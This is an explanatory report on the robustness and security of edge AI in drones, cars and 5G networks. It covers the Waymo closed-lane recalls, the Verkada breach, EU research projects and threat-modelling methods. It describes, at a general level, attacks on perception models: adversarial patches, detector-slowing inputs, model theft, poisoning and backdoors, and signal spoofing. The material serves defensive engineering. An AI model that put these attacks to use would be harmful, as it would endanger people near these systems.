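# Robustness and Security of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems

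## What edge AI is and why its failures are different

Edge AI runs a trained machine-learning model on or next to the device that senses and acts, such as a drone, a car, a heart monitor or a node of a mobile network. In cloud AI, the device instead sends its data over a network to a distant data centre, which analyses them and returns the result. TinyML is the smallest-scale form of edge AI, with models that run on ultra-low-power chips such as those in wearable sensors. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) treats edge AI and TinyML together, since in both cases the model is deployed with the device, outside the data centre's layers of protection.

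There is no sharp boundary between edge and cloud computing. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the security and safety of edge AI, that edge computing has no single strict definition. They include everything from wearable devices to small data centres on factory sites, because the defining feature is closeness to the source of the data. Some systems also split the work, running a light model on the device and a heavier one in the data centre when the connection allows it. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or cause serious damage.

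Designers accept the limits of a small computer mainly to reduce latency, the delay between a measurement and the response to it. A car that must brake cannot wait for a congested network. Local processing also saves bandwidth. An uncompressed high-definition video stream at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second, while a list of the objects in each frame fits into a few hundred bytes. Compression narrows that gap a great deal but loses some detail and adds some delay. Local processing also helps privacy, since images that never leave a device cannot leak from a server, and it lets the device keep working in a tunnel, at sea or during a network outage.

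Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. For a high-definition colour image, the input is about six million numbers, and the final output may be a set of boxes with labels and scores, such as "cable, 0.93". During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Inference is running the trained network on new input with its weights fixed. Training usually needs far more computing power than an edge device has, so it mostly happens elsewhere and the device receives the trained network.

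The network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has most of what the developer paid for. The information the network uses to recognise a cable is spread over millions of these weights rather than written in any line of the program, so an engineer cannot read through the network and confirm that it will recognise every cable, as one might check a short piece of ordinary control code.

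### A drone at 15 metres per second

A drone that inspects power lines and bridges might fly at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and carry a camera, an infrared sensor, a satellite-navigation receiver and a computer comparable to Nvidia's Jetson, a family of small modules with a built-in graphics processor. *Multi-Partner Project* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) reports GuardAI's tests on a Jetson Xavier NX. GuardAI is a European research project on edge AI for drones, connected cars and 5G networks.

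The camera delivers 30 frames a second, so the computer has 33 milliseconds to process each one, during which the drone, flying at 15 m/s, moves half a metre. Suppose the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and its model reliably detects an obstacle 25 metres ahead. Braking takes 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. The remaining 2.5 metres leave 167 milliseconds, or five frames, between capturing the image and the motors starting to respond. If a stalled connection or an overloaded processor stretches this delay to half a second, the drone needs 30 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the model recognised it correctly.

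Edge AI can also go wrong in less obvious ways. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model get it wrong. A hardware fault is an error in the machine itself, such as when radiation, ageing or an attack turns a stored 0 into a 1. It can corrupt a weight or a result even though the software runs exactly as written. Model theft is copying a model, or building a working imitation of it, without the owner's permission.

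### Safety and security

Safety means that a system causes no harm, and security means that no attacker succeeds against it. Engineers usually divide security into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or software without authority) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). Wingarz and colleagues define harm to society, as well as to people and property, as a safety problem. For a drone or a car, physical harm is the more pressing concern.

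Safety and security can each fail alone. If a drone flies into an unlit cable in fog, safety has failed without an attacker. In 2021, intruders accessed 150,000 live customer cameras from Verkada, which ran AI on the device. The company had neglected basic measures such as unique, complex passwords. The intruders also accessed audio recordings, physical addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. Oesch and colleagues describe this as a security failure that caused a loss of privacy.

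In safety-critical systems, a security failure can lead to a safety failure, sometimes much later. Savva and colleagues describe a direct route, in which an attacker changes a drone's sensor data and the drone misidentifies an object or misreads its surroundings. A slower route starts with theft. Someone recovers a crashed inspection drone and copies its model's weights, while the owner may assume the drone is lost. The thief can then test thousands of patterns on the copy, unobserved and with no deadline, until one of them hides a pylon from the model. If that pattern is painted on a real pylon, any other drone running the same model may fail to detect the pylon and hit it. The pattern may quite possibly also work against different models for the same task, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

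Security measures can also do harm. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, which is sensible if the device has been stolen. But Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who deliberately triggers this response might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. Drones have the same problem, since a computer that locks itself in mid-air to protect its secrets can no longer control the aircraft.

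### What changes outside the data centre

All of the failures above also occur outside edge systems. Cloud models misread images, and servers have memory errors. But six conditions of edge deployment make these failures more likely or harder to contain.

An edge device has little computing power and little energy. A cloud operator can rent another processor to run a second model that checks the first, but on a drone an extra processor adds weight and uses battery power needed for flight. Savva and colleagues note that methods for making models robust often add more computation than edge hardware can handle. (They use "robust" to mean resistant to deliberate manipulation. More broadly, robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when anything disturbs its inputs, by accident or on purpose.) Designers also have to compress the model to fit the device, for instance by storing its numbers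 with fewer bits, and compression can itself reduce robustness. A defence that works well on a large model in a laboratory may therefore be too slow for the drone, or may no longer work on the compressed version that the drone can run.

Edge AI also has hard deadlines, so a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. Designers have to limit the slowest case, because average speed is a poor guide to whether the system will meet them. A detector that takes 20 milliseconds on most frames is well within a 33-millisecond limit, but if one frame in a thousand takes 200 milliseconds, the drone exceeds its five-frame allowance about every half minute. Each protective step, such as decrypting weights or cleaning up an image, also uses part of the available time.

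Edge AI also operates in environments that nobody controls. Light and weather change quickly, lenses get dirty, and the camera will eventually record a scene unlike anything in the training data. Anyone can also put a manipulated image in front of the camera, for example by hanging a printed sheet on a bridge, whereas sending one to a cloud service normally requires an account, or at least a connection that the operator can log and block.

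An attacker may be able to hold the device, since drones crash and thieves can take sensors off their poles. Oesch and colleagues describe how a person with the hardware can try the debugging connectors, extract the firmware, or measure power use and electromagnetic emissions to recover keys and weights. Encrypting the stored network helps only up to a point, because its weights may still be exposed while it runs. Oesch and colleagues expect an attacker with enough resources to get something out of a captured device, so the owner has to plan for what happens after a theft as well as try to prevent one.

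Edge devices have intermittent connections. A cloud operator can monitor a model continuously and withdraw a bad version within minutes, but a drone behind a hill can neither request help nor receive a correction. An attacker with a jammer can also cut the drone's connection at a chosen moment, so it needs a safe way to operate on its own. Wingarz and colleagues note that the world also gradually drifts away from what a model learned, and that keeping many scattered devices up to date is considerably harder than maintaining one central model, especially when different organisations are responsible for them.

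Finally, a manufacturer may put thousands of identical copies into the field. One correction can then repair all of them, but the copies also share every weakness. Ten drones with the same weights, shown nearly the same image of a cable in poor light, will probably all misjudge it in the same way, which ten human pilots probably would not. An attack built on one stolen model can also work on the whole fleet.

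### Waymo and the closed lanes

Such a system can fail badly with no attacker involved. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves using onboard computers. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways after several had driven into lanes closed for construction.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the company reviewed six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The filing lists two possible causes: the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to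 avoiding other freeway hazards. Better vision would fix only the first problem. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo addressed both causes with new software that recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

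Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In the same week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on November 11. Its spokesperson, in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the department will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported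 that the company then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By November 30, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but it still had no final fix for the closed-lane entries and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. The company says that the eleven incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo nonetheless calculates that, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

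Both records can be true because they measure different things. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its mileage stops before the autumn incidents. A crash count also omits any car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything, however close it came to the workers. Even if freeways were included, closed lanes would make up a tiny part of the 271 million miles, so a serious weakness there could barely change the average. The crash figures also don't show whether people drive into closed lanes more or less often than Waymo's cars do, since neither comparison counts how often human drivers do it.

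## The research projects working on the problem

GuardAI came out of a cybersecurity programme, so it concentrates on failures that somebody causes on purpose, rather than failures with no attacker, such as Waymo's cars driving into closed lanes. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funds it under the 2023 topic "Security of robust AI systems" (HORIZON-CL3-2023-CS-01-03).

EuroAccess' *Security of robust AI systems* describes a European Commission funding call for AI that withstands adversarial attacks, security planned from the start, and machine learning that uses context to become more resilient. The Commission specifically mentioned AI at the edge and data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data. It hoped the work would lead to certification schemes but did not require applicants to produce one. It set aside €12 million, enough for two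 or three projects at the expected €4–6 million each. DevelopmentAid's *Security of robust AI systems* (2022), a grant listing with later updates from the Commission, reports 54 proposals. GuardAI, CoEvolution and cPAID all won funding.

### GuardAI

GuardAI runs from October 2024 to September 2027 and has ten partners, most of them in Cyprus and Greece. The University of Cyprus coordinates it through KIOS, its research centre for critical infrastructure. KIOS and the Greek research centre ATHENA work mainly on perception models, which interpret data from cameras and other sensors. The University of York develops ways to estimate when a prediction can be trusted. CERTH, another Greek research centre, builds tools that detect attacks on networks, and CNIT, a consortium of Italian universities, works on training models across many devices. The other partners are three technology companies (Space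 Hellas, EXUS and Eight Bells), the University of Vienna's law school and Cyprus's national standards body.

The project has three main parts. The first is adversarial robustness, which means making the model itself harder to fool. One method is purification, which cleans a possibly manipulated image before it reaches the model. Savva and colleagues report a purifier that runs up to 60 times faster than the standard method.

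The second pillar is context-enhanced inference, in which a model also uses information from outside the input it is judging. For instance, a drone that receives fake satellite-navigation signals can compare the ground below with a satellite photograph of its reported location. An infrared camera or a second drone can provide a similar check. An attacker then has to fool several sources in a consistent way, which is usually harder than fooling one.

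The third pillar is security by design, which means planning for attacks while a system is being designed. GuardAI's main tool for this is a defence recommender, software that will choose protections to suit the threat and the device.

### Three places to test the defences

The first use case, under KIOS, is drone monitoring of infrastructure and populated areas. According to Savva and colleagues, testers will place adversarial patches in the scene, tamper with the video feed and jam the drones' radio links. They will measure the time from detecting an attack to countering it, the share of attacks that the defences stop, false alarms and missed attacks.

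Space Hellas leads the second, on decentralised 5G network analytics. A 5G network constantly records how many phones are registering, how much data each cell carries and how busy its processors are. Decentralised analytics process these measurements at several sites near the users, and GuardAI uses the analytics to look for attacks. An "attack generation engine" produces realistic attacks on a test network, researchers train an intrusion detector on the resulting traffic, and the detector's alerts are meant to trigger countermeasures. CERTH develops both the engine and the detector, so good results on the engine's attacks won't by themselves show that the detector can catch attacks designed by outsiders.

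Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, describe an early comparison of detection methods for this use case, using data from a small, self-contained 5G network. Two simple statistical tests detected an attacker's flood of signalling messages more accurately than machine-learning methods did. These were the Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average, and the Hampel filter, which compares each value with the median of its neighbours in time. The statistical tests did worse when an attack raised the traffic steadily instead of suddenly, and the report recommends combining both kinds of method. It gives no accuracy figures for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The result is still encouraging for small devices, because a Z-score takes almost no computation.

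The third use case is perception in connected autonomous vehicles, which exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. GuardAI has a test vehicle, an electric Polaris Ranger with an onboard AI computer and several sensors, but runs the more dangerous tests in simulation. Pikoulis and colleagues describe a simulator that combines three existing programs. CARLA draws the streets and generates the data from cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors), SUMO controls the traffic, and Artery simulates the radio messages.

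Researchers can then attack the simulated car by shifting, deleting or adding lidar points, faking the navigation signal, or forging the messages in which vehicles announce their positions. They can also run a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many vehicles. In a simulator, they can repeat a near-collision a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody could do safely on a road. The Polaris can help to show how well the results carry over to real sensors.

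### What GuardAI has delivered

GuardAI plans 25 deliverables, the formal reports and software that it owes the Commission, and only eight of them are public. Four of the eight are available:

- the project website;
- a knowledge portal, which Kyrkou, Elia and Savva (2025), in *K4AI Portal*, designed to hold datasets, code, best practices and guidance on certification, with updates twice a year;
- the first version of the technical report by Pikoulis and colleagues;
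- a standards review by Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*.

The other four are the final technical report, the defence recommender, a set of algorithms for data and model security, and a report on dissemination.

The January 2026 technical report covers many early-stage components, most of which the researchers tested separately, often on public datasets. Pikoulis and colleagues next plan broader tests, including adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. They also plan common interfaces between the tools, and trials of complete chains of defences on representative hardware. GuardAI reported the first steps towards joining its core components after a meeting in November 2025. At about its midpoint, the project therefore still had to do the hardest part, showing that the components work together within the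 time and power available on a drone or car.

Outsiders may not see all of that evidence. The analysis of attacks and risks, the detailed use-case descriptions, the integrated system, the benchmarking report and the final validation report are all labelled "sensitive". There are good reasons to keep a list of working attacks private, but a buyer who wants to know how often the defended drone still missed an attack will have to rely on what the partners choose to publish in papers and the public toolkit report.

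### CoEvolution and cPAID

CoEvolution starts from a different problem, knowing where a model came from. Makris, Fournaris and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoEvolution* that companies increasingly use ready-made models from third parties as they are, with no security guarantees. The project's partners include Siemens, Telefónica and AVL, an Austrian engineering company that works for carmakers. According to the University of Cagliari's *Progetto CoEvolution*, the project has a budget of just under €6 million and runs from November 2024 to October 2027.

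CoEvolution's central idea is a bill of materials for AI models. Software companies already use such lists to record a program's components, so that when one turns out to have a flaw, they can find every product that contains it. CoEvolution's system will record the security tests and hardening steps that a model and its data have gone through, then issue a credential that accompanies the model and that an issuer can later update or revoke. If a supplier discovers that someone poisoned one of its training sets, today it might not know which drones carry the affected models, but with good records it could identify those models and withdraw their credentials.

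However, such a record is only as reliable as the tests behind it, since a weak model can receive a credential by passing a weak test. Revocation also has to reach the device, which may be offline.

CoEvolution partly overlaps with GuardAI. Makris and colleagues also plan a system that recommends countermeasures by weighing aims such as speed and energy use against each other, and ATHENA is a partner in both projects. CoEvolution has published more than GuardAI, with 23 publications listed on CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded research, as well as technical reports on its tools and on security assurance.

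The cPAID project (Cloud-based, Platform-agnostic Adversarial AI Defence framework) aims to protect AI applications on any platform against poisoning and evasion, according to CORDIS. Evasion is the use of adversarial examples against a model already in operation. The project also supports research towards certification of robustness, security and privacy. Its methods include adversarial training (training a model on manipulated examples), explainable AI and threat intelligence, according to LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The project has 17 partners from 13 countries, according to *Horizon Europe c-PAID project launched to help organisations protect and react*, from CDSL, another group at the same university. It runs over the same dates as GuardAI. Its publications so far include a study of adversarial patches against object detectors and a survey that organises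 known attacks on AI, both listed in CORDIS's *Cloud-based Platform-agnostic Adversarial aI Defence framework*.

cPAID is cloud-based, which limits what it can do for edge devices. It can attack a model to test it, retrain it and study reports from the field, but it cannot be relied on to check each frame within the 33 milliseconds a drone has, especially while someone is jamming the connection. A drone maker might sensibly use cPAID's tools to harden a model before release, CoEvolution's records to track it and GuardAI's defences on board. GuardAI began collaborating with the other two projects in September 2025, and the three presented their work together at a webinar in February 2026, but they have not produced a joint system so far.

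CDSL puts cPAID's budget at about €5.5 million. Even without GuardAI, cPAID and CoEvolution together have a budget of about €11.5 million, nearly all of the €12 million on offer. If GuardAI received a grant in the expected range, the three projects cost between €15.5 million and €17.5 million, so the Commission probably raised the budget, unless partners contributed substantial money of their own.

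### Programmes with a different emphasis

Germany runs a competition instead of parallel consortia. Cyberagentur, the federal agency for innovation in cybersecurity, began its "Robust and Secure Machine Learning" programme in April 2023. Eleven teams developed concepts in the first phase, and a jury that included members from the federal information-security office and the armed forces chose five to continue. The teams study neural networks in general, under both targeted attacks and unforeseen inputs. The work on unforeseen inputs is closer to Waymo's problem than most of what the EU call covered.

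In Britain, twelve universities work together in the National Edge AI Hub. *Safeguarding AI* (Ojha, 2025) describes the hub's interest in how a cyber-disturbance spreads, damaging first the data, then what an algorithm learns from them, and finally the whole application. This focus puts more weight on monitoring and recovery than on stopping each attack at the input.

Two European industrial efforts have published guidance. SINTRA, a project in the ITEA research programme, has a report on protecting AI that combines several kinds of data. Its recommendations range from adversarial training to monitoring the whole system for anomalies. The *Report on Edge AI functional and non-functional requirements* (2025) has the widest scope, covering hardware, software, data, ethics and law. A list of requirements helps a designer notice missing defences, but those defences still have to be built and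 tested.

The EU has since offered more money for research on the subject. RVO's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, a Dutch government page, describes a €21.2 million call that closed in September 2026 and should fund four or five projects. The call covers adversarial attacks, poisoning and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

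### Hardware faults, stolen devices and ordinary mistakes

GuardAI's published work is strongest on model inputs and network traffic. Savva and colleagues say edge AI must withstand hardware failures and physical tampering, but none of the technologies they present corrects a flipped bit in a stored weight or prevents a thief from extracting the weights from a captured drone. The 2026 technical report has no chapter on either problem.

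GuardAI's forthcoming algorithms for data and model security may narrow the gap. So far, the project has described using encryption and statistical noise to protect information while several devices train a model together. These methods would do little to protect a stolen drone, which already holds the finished model. GuardAI also has no chipmaker among its partners, and protection against physical attack often depends on features that only a chipmaker can build in. CoEvolution does consider theft, but the attack that Makris and colleagues describe in most detail extracts secrets by sending a model many queries, which requires no access to the hardware. Designers concerned with hardware faults and physical extraction have to look mainly to other research groups.

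Worst-case timing is a less visible omission. Pikoulis and colleagues report the speed of their image purifiers in frames per second. This is an average, so individual frames could still be slow enough to miss a hard deadline.

The projects only partly address accidents that involve no attacker. GuardAI works on bad weather, failing sensors and unfamiliar scenes, and its uncertainty estimates could make a car more cautious when it cannot tell whether a lane is closed. But its planned vehicle tests measure detection time, false alarms and missed detections. An attack detector would not catch a car that has clean sensor data and recognises every cone but still drives into a work zone because it gives too much priority to other freeway hazards, as Waymo's may have done.

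## Deciding which failures and attackers to defend against

Safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to its accidental and deliberate causes, because a list of possible attacks would not include a fault like the one Waymo's cars may have had. A common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control the whole system, so engineers can also use it to find accidents in which every component works as intended.

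### From harm to cause

Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. For example, "the drone is within five metres of a cable" is a hazard, which could be caused by the model missing the cable, a gust of wind or a wrong position. "The model misses a cable" is not itself a hazard, because it describes only one component. For each hazard, engineers write a constraint, which is a requirement that prevents it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that the process takes a lot of expert labour, so companies mainly use it where failures could kill.

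The next step is to ask how each action of the system could cause a hazard. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, did this for a simulated delivery drone that a neural network steers through a forest at up to 15 m/s. They found four ways for obstacle avoidance to go wrong. The drone may fail to react to a tree, react too late, or react too weakly. It may also swerve when nothing is there, perhaps so hard that it cannot recover. A detector that never misses a tree is therefore still dangerous if it reports every shadow as one.

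The engineers look for causes only after that. In still air, the simulated drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights, although it sometimes came closer than the required 0.25 metres. Wind alone, with no attacker involved, cut its success rate to 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s, where it succeeded 95% of the time. That limit seems too generous, because one failure in 20 is far too many above a road. The 20 successes in still air are also weak evidence of reliability, because a drone that fails one flight in seven would complete 20 in a row almost 5% of the time.

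The analysis should treat late outputs separately, because an attacker can cause them without making the model wrong. Many object detectors first propose many boxes and then remove the duplicates. An image designed to produce thousands of false boxes makes the removal much slower. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes an earlier attack of this kind that raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95%. Some newer detectors skip the removal step, but *TrackFlood* (2026) instead targets the tracker, the program that follows objects from one frame to the next.

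### Four kinds of attacker

Once engineers know which outputs are dangerous, they can ask who could cause them. Oesch and colleagues distinguish four attacker profiles by their access to the device:

- **Input and query access:** the attacker can choose what the sensors pick up and observe the device's normal outputs, for example by hanging a patterned sheet on a bridge and watching how the drone flies.
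- **Software control:** the attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the parts of the processor that are isolated from them.
- **Device capture:** the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging connectors, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and try some fault injection, which means causing hardware errors on purpose.
- **Laboratory access:** the attacker can also open the chip's packaging and put tiny probes on its circuits.

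These profiles are only roughly in order of difficulty, and an attacker with more access does not always have all the powers of one with less. Someone who steals a drone does not automatically control the code in its trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that even the operating system cannot read or change. Malicious software can cause some hardware faults through the processor's power controls, without anyone touching the device. A person with a printed sheet can influence what a drone's camera records at a bridge, which a laboratory with a different drone on its bench cannot do. Protection against difficult attacks therefore doesn't guarantee protection against easy ones.

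Oesch and colleagues argue that a security claim should also state the attacker's budget, including time, equipment, and the number of queries, captured devices and side-channel traces (recordings of power use or emissions while the device computes). Suppose a manufacturer claims that nobody can copy its model with fewer than 100,000 queries. A drone that approaches a patterned sheet from 25 metres away at 15 m/s processes only about 50 frames before it arrives. An attacker at the bridge would therefore need about 2,000 passes, which makes the claim reassuring in that case. But a thief who points a captured drone's camera at a screen can get through 100,000 frames in 56 minutes, so the claim is nearly worthless against that attacker.

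### The Verkada breach

The four profiles leave out some important attackers. Oesch and colleagues treat a compromised supplier and the theft of signing keys, which are used to prove that an update is genuine, as separate scenarios. They also assume that any network the device connects to is secure.

That assumption failed at Verkada in March 2021, when hackers got in through a misconfigured customer-support server, according to CyberInsider. They did not need to fool a model, copy its weights or touch a camera. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they could reach 150,000 cameras, including some that showed patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. The government's complaint alleges at least two breaches within four months. It also alleges, as The Record reported, that Verkada had left vulnerabilities unfixed after an outside consultant assessed its security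 in February 2021.

Verkada says it has no evidence that the hackers accessed any cameras beyond some belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. The larger number matters more to a designer because it shows how much depended on a single weak point. The settlement's $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails, but the proposed order also required a security programme with outside audits.

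A similar weakness on a drone company's server that can send flight commands could cause a collision instead of a loss of privacy. The company's threat analysis therefore has to include passwords, support tools and servers as well as the drone.

### Five separate goals

Oesch and colleagues also list five goals for defenders. Three are to keep the model and its keys confidential, to preserve the integrity of the model, its settings and its updates, and to make sure that each inference runs correctly from input to output. The other two are to make the model robust to manipulated inputs and protect its training data, and to be able to contain a compromise and recover the rest of the fleet.

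Meeting one of these goals may not help meet the others. A model whose weights nobody can read may still fail to detect a pylon painted with an adversarial pattern. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer released an update, but the update may contain a backdoor. A stored model may match the approved version exactly and still give a wrong answer because a memory error corrupts a result during inference. Checking that a separate accelerator chip calculated correctly does not stop that chip from reading all the weights. An owner can cut a stolen drone off from future updates but cannot get back weights the thief has already copied.

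A supplier that promises "secure edge AI" should therefore say which goal it means and against which attacker. The five goals do not cover everything. For example, the confidentiality goal covers only the model and its keys, not the video and Wi-Fi credentials that Verkada's customers lost control of.

### The inspection drone

The losses for the inspection drone are injury to people below, damage to the power line and loss of the drone. The main hazard is coming too close to a pylon or cable. To decide which defences are fast enough, designers need to know how much time there is to prevent the harm after a failure starts.

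To stop before an obstacle straight ahead, the inspection drone must start braking within 0.17 seconds of detecting it. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) bases such calculations on the distance at which a vehicle is certain to detect an obstacle. If haze reduces that distance from 25 to 20 metres, the drone can't stop in time even if it responds instantly, and it must slow to about 13 m/s to regain the 0.17 seconds. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) calculated a similar effect for a simulated DJI drone, whose safe top speed fell from 8.83 to 1.57 m/s as its response time rose from zero to four seconds.

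The available time also depends on how the drone can move. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) describes a system that starts evading 1.5 seconds before a predicted collision, which is plenty of time for small drones that can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² or more. The inspection drone travels 22.5 metres in that time, which is also its braking distance, so if it can only brake, any further delay would cause a crash.

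The times in the table below are illustrative. They assume a pylon straight ahead, a power line 10 metres to the side, false navigation signals that push the drone sideways at 1 m/s, and a needless swerve that accelerates it at 5 m/s².

| Pipeline stage | Accidental failure | Attack | Attacker profile | Harm | Time available to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Haze or glare hides a pylon | Painted pattern hides it from the model | Input access | Collision | 0.17 s |
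| Satellite navigation | Signals reflect off steel | Counterfeit signals | Input access | Drone drifts into the line | About 10 s |
| Stored model | Radiation flips a bit in a weight | Malicious software changes weights | Software control | Missed obstacles on every flight | 0.17 s in the air, hours if a pre-flight check finds it |
| Inference | Hot processor slows down | Image produces thousands of false boxes | Input access | Drone brakes too late | 0.17 s |
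| Flight command | Shadow triggers a swerve | Pattern resembles an obstacle | Input access | Drone swerves into the line | 1.4 s |
| Radio link | Hill blocks the signal | Jamming | None of the four | Operator cannot stop the drone | Minutes, until the battery runs low |
| Lost drone | Crash in a remote place | Thief copies the model | Device capture or laboratory access | Attacks on other drones | Days or longer |
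| Fleet server | Faulty update | Intruder sends a harmful update | None of the four | Many drones fail in the same way | Until the next take-off |

Nobody can work out in 0.17 seconds whether haze, a painted pattern or an overloaded processor caused the failure. The drone's first response therefore has to be safe in all three cases, and people can investigate after it lands. When a model is stolen, people have days or more to decide what to do, provided that the owner treats a missing drone as stolen.

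The table also helps to interpret tests. For its drone use case, GuardAI lists both adhesive labels in the scene and digital changes to individual pixels. Attaching a label requires only physical access to the scene. To change pixels, an attacker has to intercept images between the camera and the model, which usually requires control of the software. An attacker with that control may also be able to change the detections or flight commands directly, so a defence that only stops pixel changes may leave them with easier ways to attack.

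### Joining safety and security analysis

Many companies have separate teams for safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which discusses the Chinese word for both ideas, cites research showing that the two professions differ in processes, language and philosophy. It also cites British government guidance that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, is incomplete if it ignores security.

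Safety and security teams treat probability differently. If a drone's camera and navigation each fail on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in a million, which a safety engineer might accept. But an attacker who can disrupt both will do so on the same flight, so multiplying the two failure rates does not measure the risk of an attack.

A team can join the two analyses by asking how an attacker could trigger each unsafe action from the hazard analysis. STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA, works this way. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces STPA-Sec to a proposal by Young and Leveson and describes a later method for finding conflicts between pairs of safety and security requirements.

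Security engineers can find candidate attacks with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) applies to drones. The letters stand for spoofing (faking an identity or signal), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining more rights than intended). For the unsafe action "the drone brakes too late", possible causes from the checklist include tampering with the video feed and overloading the processor. Engineers can then use the hazard analysis to identify which attacks could hurt someone.

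Neither method guarantees a complete list. *SAMD* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing AI-enabled medical devices, notes that existing software for such analyses relies heavily on manual work and on what its users already know about vulnerabilities. A team that has never heard of latency attacks will probably leave them out.

### When a protective response causes the harm

The analysis also has to cover the defences, because an attacker can trigger a drone's tamper response on purpose, and a false alarm can do the same damage without an attacker. Suppose one drone in a fleet of 1,000 is compromised, and a detector catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the healthy drones. The operator would quarantine about ten healthy drones along with the compromised one. Quarantining drones on the ground costs money, but a forced shutdown in flight could kill someone.

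*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) proposes estimating the risk of leaving a suspicious component connected separately from the physical harm that restricting it could cause. It also separates a component's right to report data from its rights to influence automatic decisions and to issue commands. For instance, a drone could keep showing a suspicious navigation reading to its operator while its autopilot ignores it. In a simulation of a power grid under attack, restricting commands had physical consequences of its own. The paper found no consistent improvement in control, so the method mainly helps designers see the trade-off between the two risks.

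Safety measures can also create openings for attackers. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated chemical plant with a realistic control network. After a fault, operators may switch equipment to maintenance mode or connect diagnostic tools, which can expose a computer that attackers normally cannot reach. The researchers' planning software found a route to the plant's critical failure only when they modelled these safety responses as well as attacks and faults. They confirmed every step of the route on the test network. The method covers only known vulnerabilities and written procedures, so it could miss other routes.

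A drone that lands automatically when it loses its radio link has a similar weakness. A thief with a jammer can choose when it lands, and to some extent where, and then pick it up undamaged. Landing may still be the safest response, because a drone that flies on without contact could hurt someone. But its designers have to treat jamming as a possible way to steal the drone, and protect the model accordingly.

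## Shrinking the model to fit the device

A trained model is normally a network of 32-bit numbers. Before putting it on a drone, engineers usually compress it to fit the onboard computer and run it through a compiler, a program that translates it into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Both steps change the model slightly, so either can weaken a defence.

### Four ways to make a model cheaper

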